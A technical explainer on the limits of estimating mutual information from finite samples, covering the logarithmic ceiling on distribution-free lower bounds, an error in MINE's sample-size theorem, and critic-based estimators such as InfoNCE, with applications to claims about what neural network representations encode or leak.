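# Measuring Mutual Information from Samples: Its Limits as Evidence About What AI Models Encode or Leak, and What Synthetic Benchmarks Can Validate

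## What mutual information measures and what is claimed with it

Mutual information (MI) is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 in his theory of communication, and Robert Fano later named it. Machine-learning researchers now use it to study what neural networks encode. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a series of long lists of numbers. The list computed at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer, and inspecting the numbers doesn't reveal what information they contain. MI seems a natural way to measure how much information representations contain about something else, such as the input, a label or a secret. But calculating MI requires the full joint probability distribution of both variables, and for a real model researchers only have a sample.

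### Entropy, and how much of it an observation removes

Uncertainty comes first. Write p(x) for the probability that a variable X takes the value x. The entropy of X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all values of X. The base of the logarithm fixes the unit: base 2 gives bits, the natural logarithm gives nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain the number through a guessing game with yes-or-no questions. Let X be a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/4, and c or d with probability 1/8 each. Asking "is it a?", then "is it b?", then "is it c?" takes 1.75 questions on average, which is exactly the entropy in bits. In general the best strategy needs somewhere between H(X) and H(X) + 1 questions. A variable with k possible values has an entropy of at most log k, and reaches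 it when all k are equally likely.

The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. The average matters, because a single observation can leave an observer less certain than before. What cannot happen is that observing Y raises the uncertainty on average. MI is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose a channel receives a fair bit X, flips it 10% of the time, and outputs the result Y. Before seeing Y, the receiver has one bit of uncertainty about X. Afterwards, the receiver should assign probability 0.9 to Y being equal to X and 0.1 to a flip, which leaves an entropy of 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The MI is the reduction in uncertainty, about 0.53 bits. The receiver can guess X correctly 90% of the time with little more than half of the information about it, so accuracy and MI are not interchangeable.

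There is another route to the same number, and most modern estimators take it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same values:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. MI is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of pairs (X,Y) and the product of the marginals, which are the separate distributions of X and of Y. The product describes pairs in which X and Y keep their own frequencies but are independent. In practice, one imitates it by randomly re-pairing the observed values of X and Y. For the noisy channel, the joint distribution gives probability 0.45 to each of the two matching pairs and 0.05 to each mismatched pair, while the product gives 0.25 to all four. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25),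 again 0.53 bits.

MI is symmetric, as this form shows, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent. Correlation can be zero even when they are dependent. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is its square, their correlation is zero, yet X determines Y completely and their MI is 0.92 bits.

Continuous variables rarely allow an exact calculation, with one much-used exception. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, then

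I(X;Y) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats.

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 nats, 0.9 gives 0.83, and 0.99 gives 1.96. The quantity 1 − ρ² is the fraction of Y's variance that X leaves unexplained, and each further nat requires this fraction to shrink by a factor of about 7.4. A single pair of numbers reaches 10 nats only when the unexplained fraction is down to about two billionths. The MI of independent pairs adds up, so a hundred pairs, each with a correlation of 0.9, have a total MI of 83 nats, or 120 bits. Representations often have thousands of coordinates, so large values are not unusual. As ρ approaches 1, MI grows without limit, and infinite MI is a problem for claims about networks that add no noise.

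### What processing can and cannot do to it

Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y: someone computes Z from Y, perhaps adding some randomness, without another look at X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data processing inequality. The proof splits the MI between X and the pair (Y,Z) in two ways, as I(X;Y) plus whatever Z adds once Y is known, and as I(X;Z) plus whatever Y adds once Z is known. Z adds nothing by assumption, and the amount Y adds cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z). For example, if the output of the noisy channel goes through a second channel of the same kind, the bit arrives wrong 18% of the time and the MI drops from 0.53 to 0.32 bits, which no decoder applied to the second channel's output can increase.

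Information about the input therefore cannot increase with depth in a network where each layer reads only the layer before it. The inequality also applies to probes, which are separate predictors trained to read a chosen property from a representation. A probe's output is computed from the representation, so the representation has at least as much MI with the property as the output does, even if the probe is crude. A probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, since it may be in a form that this probe cannot read.

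When the processing is invertible, the inequality applies in both directions, so MI stays the same. Rescaling a representation, rotating it or reordering its coordinates therefore doesn't change its MI with another variable. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) use this property in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* to interpret a network in which the estimated MI between the input and the last hidden layer rose during training towards that of the layer before it. They infer that the last layer had become a one-to-one map, perhaps just a permutation of the preceding bits, and was therefore redundant.

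Because reversible transformations leave MI unchanged, a photograph and a reversibly scrambled copy of it have the same MI with the label "cat", even though a person can recognise the cat only in the original. MI measures the information an ideal reader with unlimited computing power could extract, which may be much more than the next layer or an attacker can use. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trains decoders to reconstruct each layer's input, and describes its measure as closer to "V-information", the information available to a restricted family of predictors, than to MI.

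### The true value, an estimate and a guarantee

The joint distribution determines the true MI, whether or not anyone knows its value. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) remark in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that this value is notoriously hard to derive analytically, even for simple distributions. For a language model's activations on ordinary text, nobody can write down the distribution itself.

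An estimator uses a finite sample to calculate a number meant to approximate the true MI. The estimate varies from sample to sample and can be too high or too low, sometimes by a lot. The simplest estimator for discrete data, the plug-in estimator, treats the observed frequencies as if they were the probabilities. Suppose X and Y are independent, each uniform over a million values, and we draw 1,000 pairs. Almost every value in the sample occurs only once, so each value of X appears with a single value of Y and seems to determine it. The plug-in estimator therefore gives close to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even though the true MI is zero.

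A guarantee is stricter. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) consider any procedure that takes N independent samples and returns a number that, whatever the true distribution, is at or below the true MI with probability at least 0.99. Such a number is a distribution-free high-confidence lower bound. "High-confidence" means that if an investigator repeated the sampling many times, the number would exceed the true MI at most about 1% of the time. "Distribution-free" means that the guarantee holds for every distribution that could have produced the data, including one contrived to mislead, so the user need not assume that the data are Gaussian, smooth, or confined to a few values.

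The plug-in estimator fails this test because, in the example above, it overshoots by some 10 bits practically every time. A procedure that ignores the data and always returns zero passes, because MI is never negative. The usefulness of a valid bound therefore depends on how large it can get. McAllester and Stratos proved that no method can give a valid bound larger than roughly the logarithm of the sample size. In the same paper, they propose estimating MI as the difference between two estimated entropies. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the MI, but they argue that it can still be meaningful when the MI is large.

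### What researchers claim

The most modest claim made with MI is probably that a layer encodes a property. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) examines six mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks. It divides the activations into two channels and reports each channel's normalised MI with the text's language, the token's identity and the token's position. One channel carries most of the information about all three.

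Other work claims that a layer has discarded its input. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of large language models as lossy compression, in which representations first gain information about the text to be predicted and then lose information about the input. The estimates for one model, OLMo2 7B, rest on 10,000 samples of web text. However, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard transformer language models, for essentially all parameter settings, map different prompts to different internal states. The true MI between prompt and state therefore remains equal to the entropy of the prompt. The two papers can both be right, because Conklin and colleagues sort the states into soft bins and mostly measure MI with single tokens rather than whole prompts. Information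 they describe as lost can still be present in the original states.

Privacy researchers study whether a channel leaks a secret. In split learning, a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the activations to a server, so that the raw text never leaves the device. In *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, Politis and Pappas (2026) re-examined a research programme that included the claim that near-zero MI readings proved little had leaked. The readings came from a critic, a neural network trained to score true pairs above shuffled pairs, and this kind of method aims at a lower bound on the MI. In their counterexample, the secret is one of 256 equally likely symbols, the channel transmits it in plain text, and the critic gives every pair a score of zero. The MI reading is then zero, although the channel leaks all 8 bits of the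 secret.

The direction of a bound matters as much as its size. A lower bound on mutual information (MI) can support the claim that a model encodes or leaks information, because that claim means MI is at least some amount. It cannot support the claim that a model has discarded information or keeps it private, which means MI is at most some amount.

MI is also used to claim that a model has memorised its data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) start from the MI between the training data X and the trained model, H(X) − H(X|model), and separate out the part that reflects general patterns rather than the particular dataset. To measure capacity, they trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn and whose entropy can be calculated from how they were generated. GPT-type models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and one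 with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits at half precision.

### A few nats or a few hundred

MI cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. A label with ten classes has an entropy of at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats (3.3 bits), so no representation can have more MI with it than that. The token probes in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* cover the 100 most frequent tokens, which limits the MI to 4.6 nats. Whole inputs can have much higher entropy. If the tokens of a passage carry 2 nats each on average, a hundred of them carry 200 nats, or nearly 290 bits. McAllester and Stratos call a meaningful guaranteed bound infeasible when the true MI is this large, at "hundreds of bits".

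The limit barely restricts claims about a ten-class label. Such a label contains at most 2.3 nats, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so the theorem does not prevent an investigator with 10,000 examples from guaranteeing most of the information the label could contain. For the hundred-token passage, a sample size with a logarithm of 200 would be about 7 × 10^86 examples. Whether the limit matters for a claim about a leak depends on how much information the secret contains. A yes-or-no attribute such as a diagnosis has at most one bit. A random 128-bit encryption key has 89 nats, and no distribution-free bound computed from 10,000 samples could reliably certify that a channel leaks the whole key, even if the channel sent the key unencrypted.

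## Why no assumption-free guarantee can exceed about the logarithm of the sample size

Without assumptions about how the data arose, an investigator can certify only a small amount of MI. From 10,000 independent pairs, no method can reliably certify more than about 34 bits, even if the true MI is thousands of bits or infinite. McAllester and Stratos (AISTATS 2020) prove this by constructing a second distribution that has little MI but often can't be distinguished from the true one using a modest sample. A guarantee that holds for every distribution must hold for this second one, so the certified value must be low on its samples. The value must then also be low on samples from the true distribution, because they look the same.

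### The exact statement

Let B be any distribution-free lower bound on MI that uses N independent samples of (X,Y) and holds with probability at least 0.99. Theorem 1.1 concludes that for any distribution, and any N of at least 50,

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats, with probability at least 0.96.

The ceiling does not depend on the true MI, so it is the same for a weakly dependent pair as for a pair in which Y is an exact copy of X. It also holds however B is computed, whether by a neural network, a nearest-neighbour calculation or a procedure too slow to run in practice.

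B is guaranteed to be valid with probability 0.99, and the ceiling then applies with probability 0.96. No version of the theorem could raise the 0.96 to 1, because a procedure can ignore the data and return zero 99% of the time and infinity the other 1%. This procedure satisfies the guarantee, but its infinite values exceed any ceiling. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) describes this kind of procedure for a related problem.

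### A twin with a low divergence

The paper's first proof is about the KL divergence, of which MI is a special case. It assumes, in the investigator's favour, that the distribution P is known exactly and only Q has to be learned from N samples. Let B be a lower bound on D(P‖Q), computed from P and the samples, that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every P and Q. By Theorem 3.1, for N ≥ 2 and any Q, B is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

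The twin of Q is a mixture with a little of P in it:

Q̃ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P.

Q̃ gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so the ratio P/Q̃ never exceeds N. D(P‖Q̃) is the average logarithm of that ratio, so it never exceeds ln N, however large D(P‖Q) was.

We can sample from the twin by tossing a coin for each draw, where the coin lands heads with probability 1/N. We draw from P after heads and from Q after tails. The probability that all N coins land tails is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 and approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as N grows. When they all land tails, the sample consists of N ordinary draws from Q.

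The promise implies that B exceeds ln N on at most a fraction δ of the twin's samples. At least a quarter of those samples are all tails, so B exceeds ln N on at most a fraction 4δ of the all-tails samples. These have the same distribution as samples from Q, so B also exceeds ln N on at most a fraction 4δ of samples from Q. With δ = 0.01, B is at most ln N for at least 96% of samples from Q.

Suppose, for example, that P always produces one particular outcome, to which Q gives a probability of e^−100, so that the divergence D(P‖Q) is 100 nats. A thousand draws from Q will almost never contain that outcome. The twin produces it about once in a thousand draws, so the divergence of P from the twin is only 6.9 nats, yet 37% of thousand-draw samples from the twin also lack the outcome. An investigator who has not seen it therefore cannot rule out the twin, and cannot guarantee more than 6.9 nats.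 An online explainer, *Why Any Distribution-Free Lower-Bound Estimator for Mutual Information Can’t Beat ln N*, attributes the logarithm to surprise. An event of probability 1/N carries ln N nats of information, and a sample of size N can easily miss it.

To apply the theorem to MI, let P be the joint distribution and Q the product of the marginals. McAllester and Stratos call this setting "arguably awkward", since the investigator would know the joint distribution perfectly but could only sample from the marginals. The twin is also a problem, because a mixture of the joint distribution with the product of its marginals is not, in general, the product of those marginals. A method guaranteed to give a valid bound only for MI, and not for KL divergences in general, therefore need not give a valid bound for this twin. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch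 and colleagues, 2019) has the same weakness, since it states an earlier version of the argument for N samples from each distribution and extends it to MI in one sentence. The conclusion is right, but proving it for MI requires a twin that is itself a distribution of pairs.

### A twin with few outcomes

The second proof uses the fact that, for discrete variables, MI cannot exceed the entropy H(X). Certifying 50 nats of MI therefore also certifies that X has at least 50 nats of entropy. If no method can certify a large entropy, none can certify a large MI.

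Theorem 4.1 covers bounds that depend only on the sample's repeat counts, which the paper calls its type: how many values occur once, how many twice, and so on. In the sample a, b, a, c, two values occur once and one occurs twice. Suppose that B, computed from these counts, is at or below H(X) with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution. Then for N of at least 50 and any k of at least 2,

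B ≤ ln(2kN²), with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k.

The number k is a free choice. A larger k makes the ceiling more reliable but also higher.

To build the twin, list the values of X from most to least probable. If there are at most 2kN² of them, the entropy of X is at most ln(2kN²), and the result follows from the promise alone. Otherwise, keep the first kN² values with their probabilities, spread the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² values, and drop the rest. The twin has 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), however many values X has.

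The repeat counts can reveal the change only if some tail value occurs twice, which is unlikely. In the original distribution, at least kN² other values are as probable as any given tail value or more so, so each tail value has probability at most 1/(kN²). The same limit holds in the twin, which spreads a total probability of at most 1 evenly over kN² tail values. A sample of N draws contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair lands on the same tail value with probability at most 1/(kN²). The chance of any repeat in the tail is therefore at most about 1/(2k); the paper's own estimate is 0.505/k. The birthday paradox also depends on the number of pairs, since 23 people form 253 pairs, enough to make a shared birthday likely. In the tail, the probability is spread so thinly that even N²/2 pairs rarely produce a match.

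As long as no tail value repeats, each draw from the tail adds one to the number of values seen once, whichever value it was. The paper asserts that, given no tail repeats, the counts have exactly the same distribution under the original and the twin. This is only approximately true, because excluding repeats slightly changes how many draws are likely to come from the tail, by different amounts in the two cases. The proof is easy to repair by generating the two samples together, with the same draws from the first kN² values and the same positions for tail draws, so that they differ only in which tail values fill those positions. The counts then agree unless one of the samples has a tail repeat, which happens with probability at most 2 × 0.505/k = 1.01/k. On the twin, B exceeds ln(2kN²) with probability at most δ, so on the original it exceeds it with probability at most δ + 1.01/k, as the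 theorem states.

The constant 5 in Theorem 1.1 comes from the choice of k. With δ = 0.01, a ceiling that holds with probability 0.96 requires 1.01/k to be at most 0.03, so k must be at least 33.7. Taking k = 34 gives ln(68N²) = 2 ln N + 4.22, which is less than 2 ln N + 5.

The entropy of text is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, so a certified lower bound on it would show that no model could ever achieve a loss below that bound. McAllester and Stratos compare such a bound to a proof that superintelligence does not exist, and are not surprised that samples cannot supply one. Data that look random to every existing model may still follow a rule that a better model would find.

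### A shorter proof for every function of the sample

Theorem 4.1 covers only bounds computed from repeat counts, but Theorem 1.1 is stated for any function of the sample. The difference matters because practical estimators also use the values themselves, the distances between them, and which X came with which Y. The paper derives Theorem 1.1 by choosing δ and k and noting that MI is at most entropy, which does not justify the extension beyond repeat counts. A short derivation does, though it is a simplification and not the paper's own proof.

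Let P be the true distribution of pairs. Let B be any function of N sampled pairs that, for every distribution, is at most the true MI with probability at least 1 − δ.

1. Draw M = N² pairs from P and write them down as a numbered list. The twin is the uniform distribution over this list. To sample from it, pick a position at random, read off the pair, and pick again from the full list.
2. The twin's MI is at most 2 ln N. There are only M positions and the position determines X, so the entropy of X is at most ln M = 2 ln N, and MI cannot exceed entropy. If the list happens to contain the same pair twice, the entropy is only lower.
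3. The promise covers the twin. For each possible list, then, B exceeds 2 ln N with probability at most δ when its input is N draws from that list. Since this is true of every list, it is true on average over lists.
4. The N draws often hit N different positions. The second draw repeats the first position with probability 1/M, the third repeats an earlier one with probability at most 2/M, and so on. The sum is N(N − 1)/(2N²), which is less than ½. So the probability of no repeated position is more than ½.
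5. Given no repeat, the draws are distributed exactly like true samples. Whether a position repeats depends on the random positions and not on the pairs written there. N different positions hold N separate draws from P.
6. B exceeds 2 ln N on at most a fraction δ of the twin's samples, and more than half of those samples have no repeat. Among the samples without a repeat, the fraction is therefore at most 2δ, and by step 5 the same is true of real samples from P.

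With δ = 0.01, B is at most 2 ln N with probability at least 0.98. This bound is slightly stronger than the published theorem and needs no minimum sample size. For N = 100, the list has 10,000 pairs, the twin has at most 9.2 nats of MI, and a sample from it has no repeated positions about 61% of the time. A longer list raises the ceiling but makes B less likely to exceed it. With 50N² entries, the ceiling is 2 ln N + 3.9 nats and B exceeds it with probability at most 1.01%, barely more than the 1% that the trivial random procedure achieves.

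The twin is a set of isolated points, so the argument does not yet cover a B whose guarantee holds only for distributions with a density. We can extend it by adding a tiny amount of independent random noise to X and to Y after picking each position. X and Y then depend on each other only through the position, so by the data processing inequality their MI is still at most ln M. Draws from different positions now look like true samples with a little noise added. If P has a density, no test on N samples can detect this difference once the noise is small enough, so the limit of 2δ still holds. Gaussian noise also gives the twin positive density everywhere, which matches the paper's simplifying assumption that every distribution has full support. The paper instead handles continuous variables by using the fact that their MI is the supremum of the values obtained by dividing both variables into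 bins.

Statisticians know this device well. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), a textbook on predictions with guaranteed error rates, calls it the "sample–resample construction". It shows that m draws resampled from a list of M draws are within a total variation distance of m(m − 1)/(2M) of m fresh draws. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) used the device earlier, with a somewhat looser bound. Müller and colleagues apply it to the lowest error that any model in a given class could achieve. If the class is rich enough to fit many more than n² data points perfectly, a valid lower bound on this error, computed from n points, is almost always zero, so an investigator cannot establish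 that every model in the class is wrong. The threshold is the square of the sample size there too, for the same reason.

The square is necessary. If the list had only N entries, nearly every large sample from it would contain repeats, which would reveal the twin. Repeats are evidence about entropy because the chance that two independent draws of X coincide, Σ p(x)², is never less than e^−H(X). If N draws contain no coincidence among their roughly N²/2 pairs, that chance is unlikely to be far above 1/N², which certifies an entropy of at least 2 ln N minus a constant. A valid lower bound on entropy can therefore come close to 2 ln N. The ln N in the explainer's title is the limit from the KL argument only.

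### How many samples a given value requires

The ceiling 2 ln N + 5 rises by two bits each time the sample doubles and by 6.6 bits each time it grows tenfold.

| Independent samples N | Published ceiling, 2 ln N + 5 (nats) | The same in bits | Ceiling from the shorter proof, 2 ln N (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.2 | 20.5 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 27.1 | 19.9 |
| 10,000 | 23.4 | 33.8 | 26.6 |
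| 1 million | 32.6 | 47.1 | 39.9 |
| 1 billion | 46.4 | 67.0 | 59.8 |
| 10^12 | 60.3 | 86.9 | 79.7 |
| 10^14 | 69.5 | 100.2 | 93.0 |

The published formula also gives the minimum number of samples needed to certify a given amount of mutual information. Certifying 50 bits takes at least 2.8 million samples, and certifying 100 bits takes roughly 10^14. Certifying that a channel leaks an entire 128-bit encryption key takes about 1.5 × 10^18. For a hundred-token passage that carries 200 nats, the minimum is about 2 × 10^42, far fewer than the 7 × 10^86 that a limit of ln N would imply. A sample that large makes the certificate possible in principle, but a given method may still certify far less.

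N is the number of independent samples. Activations at neighbouring tokens of the same document are not independent, so a study that collects a million token activations from a few hundred documents cannot take its ceiling from the row for a million.

### The error in MINE's sample-size theorem

The logarithmic limit contradicted a published result. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced MINE, which estimates MI with a critic. Their Theorem 3 gives a number of samples n that is supposed to be enough for an accurate estimate. If all scores lie between −F and F, it reads

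n ≥ 2F² (d ln(16KL√d/ε) + 2dF + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

Here d is the number of parameters in the critic, K limits the size of those parameters, L limits how sharply the scores respond to changes in them, ε is the permitted error, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The error is the gap between the estimate and the best value the family of critics could reach with unlimited data. For a fixed family, the formula grows roughly as the cube of F, which is manageable.

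The best value a critic can reach never exceeds the true MI, so subtracting ε from the estimate would give a distribution-free lower bound. With scores between −F and F, this bound could be as high as about 2F nats. A polynomial number of samples would then be enough to certify a large MI, but by Theorem 1.1 an exponential number is needed, so one of the two theorems had to be wrong.

McAllester and Stratos found the mistake in the proof of the MINE theorem. The estimate is the average score of the true pairs minus the logarithm of the average of e^score over the shuffled pairs. Belghazi and colleagues control both averages with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to be from its expectation. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the quantities' range. The scores have a range of 2F, but their exponentials can be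 as large as e^F, and the proof uses the range of the scores for both averages. Correcting this replaces the factor F² in the required sample size with one on the order of e^(2F). For F = 10, that is about 485 million instead of 100. Since F must be at least half the MI for the estimate to reach it, the corrected sample size grows exponentially with the MI, and the theorem no longer contradicts the logarithmic limit.

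The average of exponentials is hard to estimate because rare events can make up most of it. Shift the scores so that they run from 0 to some top score s, and suppose a shuffled pair has the top score with probability 1/N. Such pairs contribute e^s/N to the true average, but there is at least a 1/4 chance that a sample of N shuffled pairs contains none of them. A bound that stays valid in those cases has to allow for the missing contribution, so it can be at most s − ln(e^s/N) = ln N.

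The correction does not affect the MINE paper's separate theorem that, given a suitable critic, the estimate converges to the true MI as the sample size goes to infinity. This theorem is compatible with the ceiling because the ceiling also rises without limit as the sample grows. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to determine how close an estimate from 10,000 samples is to the true MI.

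### What remains possible

The theorem limits only estimates that come with a guarantee. An estimator without one can return any value, and that value may be accurate. McAllester and Stratos make this point about their own difference-of-entropies estimator.

Foresti and colleagues go further than the theorem, concluding that any estimator that makes no assumptions returns at most ln N. In their example, X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y records which of n equal intervals contains X, so the MI is ln n, and a sample needs at least n draws to show every value of Y. But the sample doesn't have to contain every value for an estimator to return more than ln N. A thousand draws from 100,000 equally likely values contain about five coinciding pairs, from which one can estimate that there are roughly 100,000 values. That gives an MI of about 11.5 nats, although ln 1,000 is only 6.9. The calculation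 assumes that the values are about equally likely, and nobody could guarantee its result, but Theorem 1.1 does not exclude such an estimate.

Their estimates also level off in simple Gaussian cases where MI depends only on a correlation, and the theorem does not explain why. In single-precision arithmetic, a computer can hardly distinguish correlations that differ by a millionth. A correlation one millionth below 1 corresponds to 6.56 nats, close to where their estimates stopped rising. An estimate can therefore level off without having reached the logarithmic limit.

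Assumptions can lift the limit if they exclude the twins. A smoothed twin puts nearly all its probability into N² narrow spikes, so a known limit on how steeply the density can rise rules out the sharpest ones. In *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020) prove a guarantee for estimating entropy when the density has a known maximum slope and a known, bounded range of values. The guarantee extends to MI because MI is a combination of three entropies. They also show that no such guarantee is possible if either the maximum slope or the range is unknown, and they remark that this knowledge has to come from outside the sample. For discrete variables, the number of possible values can serve the same purpose. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) derives a sample size that guarantees any chosen accuracy, and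 this size grows roughly with the number of values of X times the number of values of Y.

Small lower bounds on MI can be guaranteed without any assumption about the distribution. One way is to divide the ranges of X and Y into a few bins, chosen before looking at the data. The number of values is then known, so the 2013 method gives a confidence interval for the MI between the binned variables. Binning is a form of processing and cannot increase MI, so the lower end of the interval is also a valid lower bound for the original pair. The bound cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of bins, and poorly chosen bins may miss the dependence altogether, but the method may be enough to support a claim of one or two bits.

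Theorem 1.1 does not cover upper bounds, which without assumptions are even harder to guarantee than lower bounds. In an example from Pichler and colleagues, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is usually independent of X. With a small probability ε, however, Y equals −X plus a random error no larger than e^−a. The MI is at least εa. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 10,000 pairs contains none of these near-copies more than 99% of the time and looks perfectly independent. Yet if a is 100 million, the MI is at least 100 nats, and this bound grows without limit as a increases. Such precision is absurd, but the distribution is valid, so a distribution-free guarantee has to cover it. No finite number can therefore be a reliable upper bound for continuous variables.

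*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) proves a parallel result for total variation distance. The twin is again made by resampling from a long list of draws. If the distributions are continuous, the other distribution gives the points on this list zero probability, so the distance between it and the twin is 1, the maximum. Any valid upper bound must therefore nearly always be 1, and no sample can certify that the two distributions are similar. Any claim that a layer has discarded its input or that a channel keeps a secret thus rests on some assumption, even if it is only a limit on the number of values the secret can take.

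## Estimators that learn to tell true pairs from shuffled pairs

Many recent estimates of MI come from critics like the one in MINE. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) lists MINE, SMILE and InfoNCE as the most prominent of these estimators. They rely on inequalities in which the MI is at least some average of the critic's scores, so researchers often call the results lower bounds. But the inequalities apply to averages over the true distribution, and researchers can only average over a sample. When the MI is large, the two averages can differ by hundreds of nats.

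### From scores to an estimate

The critic is a function T(x,y) that returns one number for each pair. In MINE, Belghazi and colleagues train it by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a batch of true pairs from the data.
2. Make shuffled pairs by joining each x to the y of a different pair.
3. Take the average score of the true pairs and subtract the logarithm of the average of e^T over the shuffled pairs.
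4. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to increase this number, and return to step 1.

After training, the number from step 3 is the estimate. *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) gives the same batch formula for tracking MI during training.

The ideal score for a pair is the logarithm of p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), the ratio of how often the pair occurs to how often it would occur if X and Y were independent. The average of this score over true pairs is the MI. In the noisy channel that flips a bit 10% of the time, the ideal scores are 0.59 for matching pairs and −1.61 for mismatched ones, and their average over true pairs is 0.37 nats.

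Each estimator subtracts a second term from the average score of the true pairs. This term cancels or penalises any constant added to every score. Without it, adding 5 to every score would raise the estimate by 5. *ML-PWS* (2025) describes MINE and InfoNCE as two ways of approximating the second term.

MINE uses the Donsker–Varadhan (DV) bound:

I(X;Y) ≥ E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T].

E_true is the average over the joint distribution, and E_shuffled is the average over the product of the marginals. McAllester and Stratos include a short proof. Multiplying the probability of every pair under the product distribution by e^T, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a new distribution R. The right-hand side equals the MI minus the KL divergence of the joint distribution from R. A divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side cannot exceed the MI. The bound is exact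 when R is the joint distribution. If a critic overstates the contrast in the noisy channel, with scores of 2 and −2, R is too extreme and the bound drops to 0.27 nats.

The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm:

I(X;Y) ≥ E_true[T] − E_shuffled[e^(T−1)].

The NWJ bound follows from the DV bound because ln z is at most z/e. NWJ is therefore never higher than DV for the same critic, but it equals the MI when the critic is the best one for NWJ, which gives the ideal scores plus 1. An advantage of NWJ is that both its terms are plain averages, so if the critic is fixed and the pairs are new, the estimate equals the bound on average. The logarithm of a sample average tends to be too low, and since DV subtracts it, the DV estimate tends to be too high. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, therefore describe the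 estimate that MINE reports as neither an upper nor a lower bound on MI.

InfoNCE comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), and some papers call it CPC after that title. It works like a multiple-choice test. The batch contains K true pairs, and for each x the critic has to pick out its partner among all K values of y. The estimate is the average over i of

ln [ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ) ) ].

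This estimate equals ln K minus the usual loss of a classifier with K options. The 2018 paper used an approximation to show that the estimate's expected value is at most the MI, and Poole and colleagues proved this without the approximation.

### Why InfoNCE cannot exceed ln K

The sum in the denominator includes the true pair's own term. Even if the critic scores every wrong candidate so low that the other terms vanish, the denominator is still 1/K times the numerator. The fraction is then at its maximum, K, so its logarithm cannot exceed ln K, whatever the data, critic or amount of training.

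K is usually the batch size, so a batch of 128 gives a ceiling of 4.85 nats however large the dataset is. An InfoNCE estimate of 20 nats would need about 485 million candidates for each x. The critic must also score every combination of x and y in the batch, so the number of scores grows with the square of K.

InfoNCE also underestimates MI when the true value is no higher than its ceiling of ln K, where K is the number of candidates. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected shortfall is at least ln(1 + (e^I − 1)/K), where I is the true MI in nats. If the true MI is 2 bits, the expected estimate is at most 1.19 bits with four candidates, even though the ceiling is 2 bits, and at most 1.93 bits with 64 candidates. When the true MI is large and equal to ln K, the expected shortfall is at least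 about one bit.

Their remedy, InfoNCE-anchor, adds a "none of these candidates" option. This sets the scale of the scores, which InfoNCE leaves undetermined, so the average score of the true pairs can serve as the MI estimate. In tests with batches of 64 on Gaussian data, images of digits and text embeddings with 2 to 10 bits of MI, its estimates were closest to the true values overall. The estimate is no longer a lower bound on MI, even in expectation.

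### The rare pairs that a sample misses

DV and NWJ have no such ceiling, but both depend on an average of exponentials over shuffled pairs, which rare pairs can dominate.

Suppose a channel copies a code that is equally likely to be any of a million values, so the MI is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Every true pair matches, but only one shuffled pair in a million does, so the ratio is a million for matching pairs and zero for all others. Its expected average over shuffled pairs is 1. But a sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs has no match 99% of the time, which makes the sample average 0. In nearly all the remaining cases there is one match, and the sample average is 100.

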